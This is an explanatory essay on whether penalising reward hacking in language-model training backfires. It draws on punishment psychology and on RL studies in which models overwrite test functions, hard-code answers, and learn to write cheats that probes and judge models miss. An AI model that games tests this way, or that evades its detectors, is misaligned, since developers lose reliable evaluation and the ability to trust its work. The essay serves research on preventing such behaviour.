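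Suppose the detector runs only on problems whose prompt names the test function, and the logit for overwriting, relative to honest work, is the sum of a general part that applies to every problem and a name-specific part that applies only when the prompt names the function. On problems that name it, each penalty lowers both parts by 1. On other problems, the overwriting goes uncaught and the reward for passing raises the general part by 1. One update of each kind therefore leaves the general part unchanged and lowers the name-specific part by 1. If the model initially overwrites half the time on all problems, then after three such pairs of updates it does so 5 per cent of the time when the prompt names the function and still half the time when it does not.

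Real steps would vary in size, but the best predictor of the penalty ends up with the most influence, much as Mackintosh's theory predicts, and no separate attention term is needed. The model has learned when to refrain from overwriting tests. Its tendency to overwrite them elsewhere has not changed, because the rewards there balanced the penalties.

The advantage is a looser counterpart to surprise in Pearce and Hall's theory, since both depend on how far an outcome differs from what is usual. In their theory, surprise at what follows a cue affects how much the animal learns from that cue next time, whereas an advantage sets the size of only one update. An advantage also doesn't shrink just because a penalty has become predictable. In GRPO, an answer using a trick that is always penalised still gets a large negative advantage if it is the only bad answer in its group.

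People also differ from such a model in that they treat punishment as a message. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked how people use punishment when they teach, and compared two assumptions a teacher might make about a learner. One is that the learner maximises reward, so it adds up all the feedback it expects and looks for the behaviour with the highest total. The other is that the learner reads feedback as a comment on its last action, so it takes praise to mean that the action was right and a scolding to mean that it was wrong.

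In the first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. After each move, they chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the responses for a loop of six moves, in which a dog walks towards the house, turns back through the garden and returns to its starting point. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20. A dog that maximised reward would have learned to keep repeating this loop through the garden.

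Most participants thought that dogs take future praise into account, since 92 per cent said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to no feedback at all. The loop persisted when 37 other people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. On the last day, 24 of them still gave the loop a positive total, although the average had fallen to +0.67. People seem to have used feedback to tell the dog which moves were right, without working out how much reward it would add up to. However, 17 of the 39 people in the first experiment rewarded a dog for being on the path even as it walked away from the house, which does not quite fit that explanation. The experiments measured only how people give punishment, not how a child or a dog interprets it.

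In reinforcement learning, the same feedback counts towards a total that training tries to increase. Suppose a coding agent works on a long task, and a developer gives it −0.5 each time it breaks a test and +1 each time it repairs one. The developer means that breaking tests is bad and repairing them is good. But an agent that breaks a test and then repairs it gains 0.5 each time, so training could make it break tests more often despite the penalty. The cause would be the larger reward for the repair, though an observer might suspect that the penalties had drawn the agent to breaking tests. If the penalty for breaking a test equalled the reward for repairing it, the agent would gain nothing by doing both.

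A person who hears "that was wrong" can also ask which part was wrong, or infer it from what the speaker probably wants, whereas the training algorithm receives only the numerical penalty. A language model can interpret a penalty in this way only if someone describes it in text that the model reads.

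## Penalising a behaviour and describing it are different signals

If a developer writes "do not overwrite the tests" into the coding model's prompt, the model reads about the trick before every answer. A penalty comes after the model answers, and the next prompt does not mention it. Much of the intuition that penalties backfire comes from instructions such as "don't think of a white bear", which tends to make people think of one.

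### The white bear experiment

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to sit alone and speak their thoughts into a tape recorder for two five-minute periods. In one period the students had to "try not to think of a white bear", and in the other they had to try to think of one. Half began with each task. They rang a bell whenever the bear came to mind. The table gives the average number of times a student rang the bell, mentioned the bear or did both at once.

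| Order of tasks | While avoiding the thought | While trying to think of the bear |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided it first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Thought of it first | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The students thought of the bear much less when they tried to avoid it, though still more than once a minute. Afterwards, students who had first avoided the thought had about a third more thoughts of the bear than students who had started by thinking of it. This is called the rebound effect. It was weaker in a second experiment when the researchers gave students a particular thought to turn to instead, much as Whiting and Mowrer's rats stopped using a punished route once they had another way to reach the food.

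Wegner later proposed that two mental processes cause these effects. One deliberately searches for other things to think about, which takes effort. The other automatically checks whether the unwanted thought has returned, which keeps the mind sensitive to it. If a second task takes up the effort needed for the search, the checking continues and the unwanted thought returns.

Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, pooled 31 studies that compared people avoiding a thought with people concentrating on it. Those who had avoided the thought had more of it afterwards, by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the avoiding group would have more of the thought than a random person from the concentrating group about 55 per cent of the time. This rebound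 was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, but Wang and colleagues warn that the correction is imprecise when results vary this much.

While people were still trying to avoid the thought, they had far less of it than people who concentrated on it (a difference of −1.38). The difference reversed to +0.34 when they also had to do another task, such as memorising a string of digits. Part of the reversal may come from the comparison group, because the extra task also makes it harder to concentrate on a thought.

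In other experiments, suppression made thoughts harder to recall. In the think/no-think procedure, people learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs and try not to think of the second. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reports that they later remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs they had not seen again. She concludes that healthy people can suppress thoughts effectively and that the evidence for paradoxical effects is insufficient. *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* describes people who practised suppressing their own fears. Three months later, they remembered those fears about as well as comparison fears, so the effect of suppression on memory had faded, but there was no rebound.

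Even a large rebound would be weak evidence about punishment. Wegner's students had to remember an instruction for five minutes and check their thoughts against it, but nothing unpleasant happened when they thought of the bear. Niczyporuk's definition of thought suppression explicitly excludes punishing oneself for an unwanted thought. During ordinary penalty training, the coding model is given no such instruction, and the update does not require it to check for overwriting as it writes.

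### Telling a language model not to mention something

A prompt that forbids a word more closely resembles the white bear instruction. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models with 5,000 such prompts. Each prompt introduced a topic, such as a trip to Paris, and forbade a word, such as "Eiffel". Up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text followed, consisting of text about the topic, grammatical filler or a repetition of the surrounding text. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to write the forbidden word next.

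Mann and colleagues report a rebound in most of the models, strongest after text about the topic and weakest after repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed little rebound or even the reverse. The researchers also disabled attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, one at a time. Early layers mostly made the forbidden word less likely, while some heads in the middle layers made it more likely. Of all the heads, 27 per cent contributed to the rebound and 30 per cent reduced it.

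However, the rebound in these results is relative to the word's probability after the longest distracting texts. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and the word's probability just after the instruction is 1 in 250, the rebound is two bits, because the probability has doubled twice. Language models often repeat words they have just read, so an instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower could produce the same rebound. The measure also averages zero for the longest texts by definition, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that longer distractions intensify the rebound.

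A fairer comparison keeps the word in the prompt and changes only whether the prompt forbids it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) does this by measuring how well a concept can be recovered from a model's internal state. The concept was easiest to recover when the prompt only mentioned it, somewhat harder when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and far harder when the prompt did not contain it. A few attention heads responded more strongly to suppression than to mention, but the models as a whole did not consistently do so.

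### Whether avoiding a concept requires activating it

Mann and colleagues assume that a model must activate a concept internally to suppress it. Two 2026 studies of how models process the word "not" suggest that this is only partly true.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and on the same sentences without "not". Given two endings, the models preferred the correct one for 92 to 97 per cent of the positive sentences but only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated ones, which is close to chance. A typical mistake was completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

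Adding the negation shifted the models' preference towards the right answer in at least 95 per cent of the pairs, so the errors only look like a white bear effect. The shift was often too small to make the models prefer the right answer. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention in later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated concept as if the "not" were absent. When they disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, Mistral-7B's accuracy on negated sentences rose from 45 to 66 per cent. They chose the layer that gave the best score on these sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

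They then looked for the parts of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that handled negation correctly. A model could promote everything related to animals and then suppress amphibians, or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a new internal representation that directly promotes words such as "mammal". The models did both, but the second method contributed more. In more than 80 per cent of the examples, attention in the middle layers promoted concepts that fitted the negated phrase.

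Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used questions that do not contain the answer the model has to avoid, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered a question correctly without the "not", it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. The rate was 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

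When an open model succeeded in avoiding "Madrid", it did so partly because attention heads that would normally retrieve the word became less active. Other heads strengthened the information that the answer should be a city, and some neurons promoted an alternative such as "Paris".

Naming "Eiffel" in a prompt unavoidably causes some activation, because a model can hardly read the prompt without processing the word. But the "not" in the question about Spain did not strengthen the retrieval of "Madrid", so avoiding an answer does not always require activating it more. These results do not show that the models completely stopped retrieving "Madrid".

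Yoon and colleagues think that relying on suppression is also why models fail. Research suggests that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. A model that only weakens the retrieval can still answer "Madrid" if its original preference for that answer was strong. On this account, bringing the forbidden answer to mind can help avoid it, which is the opposite of what the white bear example suggests.

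### Training on documents about cheating

Training on documents changes a model's weights and makes the text of those documents more likely, so it is a better test of whether describing a behaviour encourages it than an instruction in a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic generated two large sets of documents about Claude, the company's model. In one set, Claude always exploits its reward when it can. In the other, it never does and always follows the user's intent. Both sets discussed reward hacking without giving examples of it and used its vocabulary about equally often.

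The researchers trained several models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. For example, a request for a persuasive phone review tempted the model to exaggerate the phone's features. The table shows results for two models as percentages of responses. "Reasoning about reward" means that the model discussed how to get a high reward in its notes before answering.

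| Model and measure | Before | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| XL: reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The models mostly moved towards the behaviour that the documents attributed to Claude. If naming cheating were enough to encourage it, both sets of documents should have increased it. Two of the other models were exceptions. The documents about cheating did not increase cheating in one, and the documents about honesty did not reduce it in the other, a small model that often failed to stay on task.

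The documents about honesty made the models reason about reward slightly more often. Hu and colleagues checked the XL model's responses and concluded that the increase was real. They attribute it to documents claiming that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. A model can therefore reason about a subject more often while showing less of the related bad behaviour.

One test closely resembled the coding example, because the model could see the code that would grade its answer and could overwrite the test function. After brief further training that rewarded only correct formatting, the original Haiku model tried to overwrite the function in 0.02 per cent of cases, compared with 0.09 per cent for the model trained on documents about cheating and 0.01 per cent for the one trained on documents about honesty. Only the model trained on documents about cheating succeeded,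 in 0.03 per cent of cases.

These effects weakened when Hu and colleagues added more realistic later training, using either imitation of good conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Attempts to overwrite the tests fell to or near zero under every method. Training on the documents about cheating still led to slightly more reward hacking in the milder tasks, though some of the differences may be due to chance. The benefit of the documents about honesty survived reinforcement learning but disappeared after imitation.

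Some effects could also return after further training. In another experiment, models trained to be helpful reasoned very little about reward. The researchers then rewarded them for answers that included reward hacks. All the models cheated more, but those that had earlier read about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. The two sets contained 92 and 150 million tokens, and the models went through them three times at the end of their initial training, which made the claims unusually prominent. Such text makes up a far smaller share of ordinary training data. The experiment also did not penalise cheating, so it cannot show what a penalty would have done.

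### Honest answers that still carry the idea

Cheating can also increase when a model trains only on honest answers. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems with the tests shown in the prompt. One test in each problem was wrong, so the model could pass all of them only by writing a special case for that test. The experiment had three steps:

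1. The researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special cases. With this instruction, the model cheated 28 per cent of the time.
2. They generated ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats, partly by reading the answers themselves. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model to imitate these examples. In one version, they kept the instruction in the prompt. In the other, they removed it.

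When the instruction stayed in the training prompt, the model cheated less on new problems of the same kind. After training without the instruction, it cheated significantly more than before training, even though every answer it had imitated was honest.

The examples contained the model's reasoning as well as its code. Half of them mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent identified the incorrect test. In one example, the model considered adding a special case and then wrote the correct function. Training a model to imitate examples makes a kind of text more common if it appears more often in the examples than in the model's own responses to the same prompt. The original instruction had presumably encouraged the model to write about passing tests, and training on the examples without that instruction taught it to do so unprompted.

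A simple model shows how this could outweigh the honest endings. Suppose the model cheats only after thinking about how to pass the tests. If $m$ stands for having that thought, then

$$P(\text{cheat}) = P(m)\,P(\text{cheat} \mid m)$$

Suppose the model thinks of cheating on 20 per cent of problems and cheats on half of those, so it cheats on 10 per cent of all problems. If training makes it think of cheating on 50 per cent of problems but act on the thought only 30 per cent of the time, cheating rises to 15 per cent. But a model that already thinks of cheating on 90 per cent of problems has little room for that figure to rise. If it acts on the thought 80 per cent of the time and training lowers this to 50 per cent, its cheating falls from 72 to 45 per cent.

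These numbers are invented, but the results for other models fit the pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the instruction increased cheating in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Every model still cheated more after this training than after training with the instruction.

The results from these other models also help rule out subliminal learning as the sole explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data generated by a similar model, even though the data does not seem to express the trait. The researchers expected that a purely subliminal effect would not carry over to a different base model. The observed effect did carry over, but it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

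The experiment did not completely isolate the reasoning. One reader suggested training on the code alone, and expected most of the increase to disappear. The researchers agreed this would be a valuable test, but the report does not include it. They observed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

Alex Turner, who supervised the work, thinks the result supports his view that reward strengthens the computations behind an answer. One reader objected that the experiment shows only that the written reasoning matters. Training favours whatever weight changes most easily make the text more likely, and these need not strengthen the computation that originally produced it. The objection does not affect the practical point, since the written reasoning is part of the text the developer chose to train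 on.

### Whether training makes the text more likely or less

These results suggest that training might encourage a behaviour by naming it if the update makes the text that names or plans the behaviour more likely. The table applies this rule to several ways of discouraging the coding model from overwriting its tests.

| What the developer does | Text that names the trick | Direct effect of the update on that text |
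|---|---|---|
| Penalises an answer that plans and carries out the overwriting | The answer | Less likely |
| Puts "do not overwrite the tests" in the prompt | The prompt | None, though the model reads it |
| Trains on documents about models that never overwrite tests | The documents | More likely |
| Trains on honest answers that discuss overwriting more than the model normally would | The reasoning | More likely |
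| Uses DPO to prefer "I will not overwrite the tests" to an answer that overwrites them | The preferred answer | Usually more likely |

More text about overwriting does not necessarily lead to more overwriting, as Anthropic's documents about honesty showed, so the developer also has to consider the text's claims about the behaviour. Roger's model learned something about passwords from penalties that made them less likely, so reducing the amount of text does not guarantee that a model knows less.

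Both kinds of push can occur in the same GRPO group. Suppose the model writes eight answers. Seven are honest and score 1, and one overwrites the tests and scores 0. Each honest answer then has an advantage of about +0.38, and the cheating answer has an advantage of about −2.65. If the cheating answer and three of the honest ones begin with the same sentence about the tests, the pushes on that sentence add up to about −1.51, so it becomes less likely. If the developer instead drops the cheating answer and rewards the honest ones without subtracting the group's average score, every push on the sentence is positive.

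## Choosing between penalising, discarding and replacing bad outputs

A developer who catches a coding model overwriting its tests can penalise the answer or discard it from the training update. If penalties make a behaviour more prominent, models trained with penalties should cheat more than models trained with the bad answers discarded. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) tried both methods in *Steering RL Training* and found that the penalised models cheated less.

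### The same cheating, penalised or discarded

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming puzzles, with its thinking mode off. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer. If the model wrote its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, but the researchers didn't tell it this. Passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. They trained each version with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 answers to each problem, and repeated the training with three random seeds, which change the order of the problems.

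The detector was perfect because the researchers also ran the real tests. It flagged an answer if the code passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. One version of the training took 3 points off a flagged answer, and the other left the answer out of the update. The table shows the rate of cheating on new problems.

| Training | Answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09%, including failed attempts |
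| Loophole open, no detector | 79% |
| Flagged answers penalised | about 0% |
| Flagged answers discarded | 0.9% |

The new problems used other names for the test function, so the penalties had not merely taught the model to avoid one name.

Some cheating remained after screening because the detector did not count an answer as cheating if it overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. Such answers stayed in the update and earned full marks. Suppose four of the model's 16 answers are honest and correct, five are honest and wrong, six are cheats, and one overwrites the tests but has correct code. If the developer discards the six cheats, five of the remaining ten answers score 3.5 and five score 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1. The only overwriting left in the update is in a correct answer, so overwriting becomes more likely.

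If the developer penalises the six cheats instead, each scores 0.5, like an honest failure, and has an advantage of about −0.67. The right answer that overwrites has an advantage of about +1.48, so the net push on overwriting is about −2.6. With this penalty, overwriting becomes less likely whenever the answers that overwrite are right less often than the whole group. Screening removes the cheats, which would have shown this lower rate of right answers. In the screening runs, attempts to overwrite the tests persisted and grew, even though no successful cheat contributed to an update.

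This is the best available evidence against the claim that penalties raise recurrence, because the two versions differed only in what happened to flagged answers. However, it covers only one small model and three seeds, and it doesn't measure availability, since nobody retrained the models to see how quickly the cheating came back.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) later ran screening with perfect labels on ten seeds for 400 steps, and cheating took over in four runs. If that is the true rate, three runs would all avoid it by chance about one time in five, though the longer training may also have contributed to the takeovers. The earlier figure of 0.9 per cent therefore makes screening look safer than it is.

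### What an inaccurate detector costs

Outside experiments, developers rarely have a perfect detector. *Steering RL Training* also tested a probe, a judge model, and detectors with 90 and 70 per cent accuracy, which the researchers simulated by flipping correct labels at random. Across all the detectors, cheating rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run.

Penalties harmed coding skill more than screening did. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3), a noticeable difference given that the model solved only about 12 per cent of the test problems before training. When the detector flags an honest answer by mistake, screening wastes the answer, whereas a penalty makes the model less likely to produce anything in it, including good code. With the perfect detector,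 neither method had this problem, and both versions outperformed a model trained without the loophole, though the researchers could not explain why.

Screening fails when the detector flags too many answers. In one run, the probe began flagging more than half of them. The few cheats it missed then made up much of the remaining answers, and cheating took over within a few steps.

Penalties from realistic detectors worked less well in the 2026 experiments. Most of these runs ended in cheating because the models learned to write cheating answers that the probe or the judge missed. Simulated detectors did as well or better, even at 70 per cent accuracy, because their random errors gave the models no pattern to exploit. Wong and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness may matter more than its accuracy before training. Every run without a detector also ended in cheating, so these failures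 do not suggest that penalties attract a model to cheating.

A penalty can also make the detector less accurate without any visible sign. In one run, penalties from a probe that flagged answers very readily prevented cheating throughout. But after training, the probe detected 48 per cent of known examples of cheating, down from 89 per cent before. Screening with a probe did not change the model's internal representations in this way, although some of those runs still ended in cheating. Screening had no advantage when the detector was a judge model. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening when the detector is a probe.

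### How large the penalty has to be

The failed penalty run in *Steering RL Training* shows how a penalty can be too small. The detector caught 90 per cent of cheats. A caught cheat scored 0.5 and a missed one 3.5, so cheating averaged 0.8, while an honest wrong answer scored 0.5. GRPO therefore favoured cheating over honest failure. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4 instead of 3 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1.

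The same reasoning gives a general condition. If cheating always passes the tests, which earns $R$, and an honest attempt passes with probability $s$, cheating gains $R\,(1-s)$ over honest work before any penalty. As before, a penalty $c$ costs cheating $c\,(h-f)$ more on average, where $h$ and $f$ are the shares of cheats and honest answers that the detector flags. Honest work pays better only if

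$$c > \frac{R\,(1-s)}{h-f}$$

With $R=3$, $h=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, the penalty has to exceed 3.75 on a problem the model never solves, but only about 2.4 on one it solves 35 per cent of the time. These thresholds are calculated from average rewards, and nobody seems to have tested the calculation as a rule for setting penalties.

The 2026 experiments show that a penalty can be too weak or too strong. Penalties worth half the reward for a correct answer did not reduce cheating. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice that reward, 40 per cent of runs collapsed. Nearly every answer then lost some points, and the models ended up writing answers that drew little penalty but did not attempt the problem.

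### Making honest work pay better

Under the condition above, a smaller penalty is enough when honest attempts succeed more often. Wong and colleagues tested the effect of easier problems by replacing the standard training set, on which the model initially solved 20 per cent of problems, with one on which it solved 49 per cent. Without any detector, cheating took over in 60 per cent of runs instead of all of them, and started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not simply delayed the cheating.

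Rewarding a good alternative therefore works to some extent without penalties, much as rats permanently abandoned a punished route once they had another way to the food. It also makes penalties safer, since Zhu and colleagues found that rewards at a tenth of their normal weight were enough to prevent the decline they saw in long training runs that used only penalties.

Reinforcement learning can reward a better answer only if the model sometimes produces one. GRPO failed to stop Qwen3-4B from following false hints when too few of the model's sampled answers resisted them. In such cases, the developer can first train the model to imitate some good answers.

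Some tasks have no honest solution, for example because a test is wrong. The model then needs an alternative to cheating, such as reporting the fault. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) studies this approach. By the reasoning above, reporting a real fault would have to earn more reward than cheating does after penalties. Reporting a fault in a working test would have to earn nothing, or the model could learn to report one whenever a problem is difficult.

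### Removing the reward that causes the behaviour

The other way to change the balance is to reduce the reward for the bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of accidental reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175 per cent more often, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. The increase grew with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that the "Nerdy" personality produced 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions but only 2.5 per cent of all answers. By these figures, Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 80 times as often as other answers. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

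That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI attributes the spread to learning that carried over between prompts and to the reuse of some of the model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, which made creature words even more common. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and a related habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

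OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which told the model never to talk about goblins, several other creatures or animals in general unless they were clearly relevant.

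The goblins returned in GPT-5.5 because the habit was already in its training data, though someone who saw only the outputs might have blamed OpenAI's attempt to suppress them. A penalty on the word "goblin" would probably have been a poor repair, because the Nerdy reward would have kept encouraging goblins and the model could have switched to trolls and pigeons, which the same reward might also have favoured. This is an inference, since OpenAI doesn't report trying such a penalty. Its account also doesn't report how often a model trained entirely after the repair mentions goblins, so it gives better evidence of what caused the habit than of how well the repair worked.

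### Filtering the data before reinforcement learning

Even a small share of cheating examples in the training data can lead a model to cheat after later reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checked the answer in another, and let them edit both. Before reinforcement learning, the models were trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2 per cent of these solutions involved cheating, because the researchers had kept every solution that passed the check. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles. The same model did not learn to cheat when it was trained with reinforcement learning alone.

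The researchers then compared several remedies on this model.

| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to alter the tests | Below 20% | Fell to zero with strict wording, about 40% with milder wording |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell at first, then partly recovered |
| Penalties | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising |
| Cheats removed before the imitation stage | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

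The penalties deducted between 0.25 and 0.75 from a reward of 1, so a cheat still scored more than an honest failure. Larger penalties worked better. The small ones may have been enough because the model could learn to solve most of these puzzles for the full reward.

Penalties also reduced cheating in other settings. As the penalty increased, cheating solutions fell from 38 to 15 per cent of those that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. On a set of LeetCode problems, the share fell from 14 to 3 per cent. If penalties had only taught the model to avoid cheating where it would be caught, these rates should have stayed about the same.

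Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering when a developer has the resources to check the data once, and penalties otherwise. Filtering removes examples of cheating but leaves the loophole open, and two of the eight models they tested found it with no bad examples. Filtering by outcome can also keep honest solutions whose reasoning encourages cheating, as happened with GPT-4o-mini.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

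Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, which the developer removes when the model goes into use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B to imitate solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. In the inoculated version, the prompts asked for code that worked only on that test. When run without that instruction, the model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than it had before training.

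Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish, it later answered in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. The softmax formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. The push on a rewarded token is proportional to $1-p$, so if the instruction raises a cheat's probability from 1 to 90 per cent, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

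This explanation fits the GPT-4o-mini experiment, where cheating increased only when the training prompts left out the original instruction. It also suggests choosing instructions that already produce the behaviour reliably before training. Such instructions tended to work better in four of the settings that Wichers and colleagues tested (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). But in one setting, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if..." removed much of the benefit. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions for some traits often failed to elicit the trait at all, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests.

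The method makes the behaviour recur less often, but prompts can still easily bring it out. Tan and colleagues found that various prompts did so, even one telling a model trained on insecure code that it writes secure code. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the rate of misaligned answers was 0.21 with the ordinary prompt, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, and 0.51 when it mentioned a quarantine, as the training prompts had in effect done. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes inoculating more selectively so that fewer prompts trigger the behaviour.

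Both 2025 papers used imitation. *Steering RL Training* tested inoculation with reinforcement learning and found that its protection was incomplete and erratic. Some models rarely cheated without the instruction, while others had almost fully learned to cheat. The instruction that protected best also reduced coding skill the most. Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking had more success with a different aim, which was to stop cheating from spreading into broader misbehaviour. Inoculation achieved this, and so did penalties with a perfect detector.

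### When to penalise, and how hard

A developer should first look for the reward that reinforces the behaviour, and either remove that reward or close the loophole, for example by making the test files read-only. No experiment here compares this with a penalty, but the calculation above and the goblin case both favour it. If the model will be trained to imitate examples before reinforcement learning, it is also worth removing the bad examples beforehand. This worked best in the one model where Khalifa and colleagues compared the options.

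Penalties make sense when the loophole has to stay open, the detector is accurate and the model already produces some good answers. The experiments with perfect detectors support this directly. If the detector often flags honest work, or reads the model's internal state, screening is the better choice, but it needs a broader rule that covers every answer that overwrites the tests, including those that fail or turn out to be right. That advice is mostly inferred from the runs in which attempts increased. Wong and colleagues combined screening with a more sensitive probe and easier problems in a medical chat task, where the model learned to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses. The rate of wrong agreement fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a detector. In a biography-writing task, however, screening slightly weakened the protection.

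The developer should use the condition above to set the size of the penalty, based on the hardest problems in the training set and the detector's error rates measured during training rather than before it. If the required penalty is very large, the developer should improve the detector or add easier problems before raising the penalty further. Experiments support avoiding both very small and very large penalties, but the exact threshold is an inference.

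In GRPO, the penalties stop by themselves once the model stops producing the penalised behaviour, but the detector should stay on for as long as the reward function has the loophole. Otherwise, a model that rediscovers the loophole by chance would earn the full reward. In DPO, once a rejected answer is rare, the developer should stop penalising it or use a gated penalty. Further penalties may do nothing to remove the knowledge behind the answer, judging by the results of Luo and colleagues, who did not test DPO.

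The clearest things to keep out of the penalised examples are real passwords and working exploits that the model doesn't already know, given what Roger's small model learned from penalties alone. Rejected answers that closely resemble the preferred ones should also be left out, since pairs in which both answers were refusals made chat models refuse less. In GRPO, token-level penalties can serve the same purpose. It is also safer not to penalise the model's written reasoning, so that it stays legible.

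### Three measurements to take afterwards

Each measurement needs to be compared with the same measurement on a copy of the model trained the same way but with screening. Both versions need to be trained with several seeds because the results varied so much between runs.

The developer should first measure how often the behaviour recurs on new problems. If about 3,000 answers contain no cases, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. Other kinds of cheating should be counted separately, since a penalty can make one kind less likely and another more likely. People or a freshly trained detector should check the answers, because the detector used in training may have become less reliable.

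The developer next tests how available the cheating still is by giving both models the same small doses of cheating examples, say 10, 50 and 200, and recording how often they cheat after each. Prompting the models to use the trick is a quicker additional test. If both start from a similar rate of cheating and the penalised model relapses after fewer examples, that is a reason to prefer screening. Until someone runs this comparison, the advice to penalise is based on how often cheating recurs.

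The third measurement is how much the model's behaviour depends on the penalty cue, tested on matched problems with and without the cue and again in a different kind of task. Suppose the cue is the name of the test function, and the penalised model cheats on 0.1 per cent of problems that include the name and 8 per cent of those that don't. A larger penalty on problems with the name would do little to reduce the 8 per cent rate, but running the detector on problems without it would penalise the remaining cheating.
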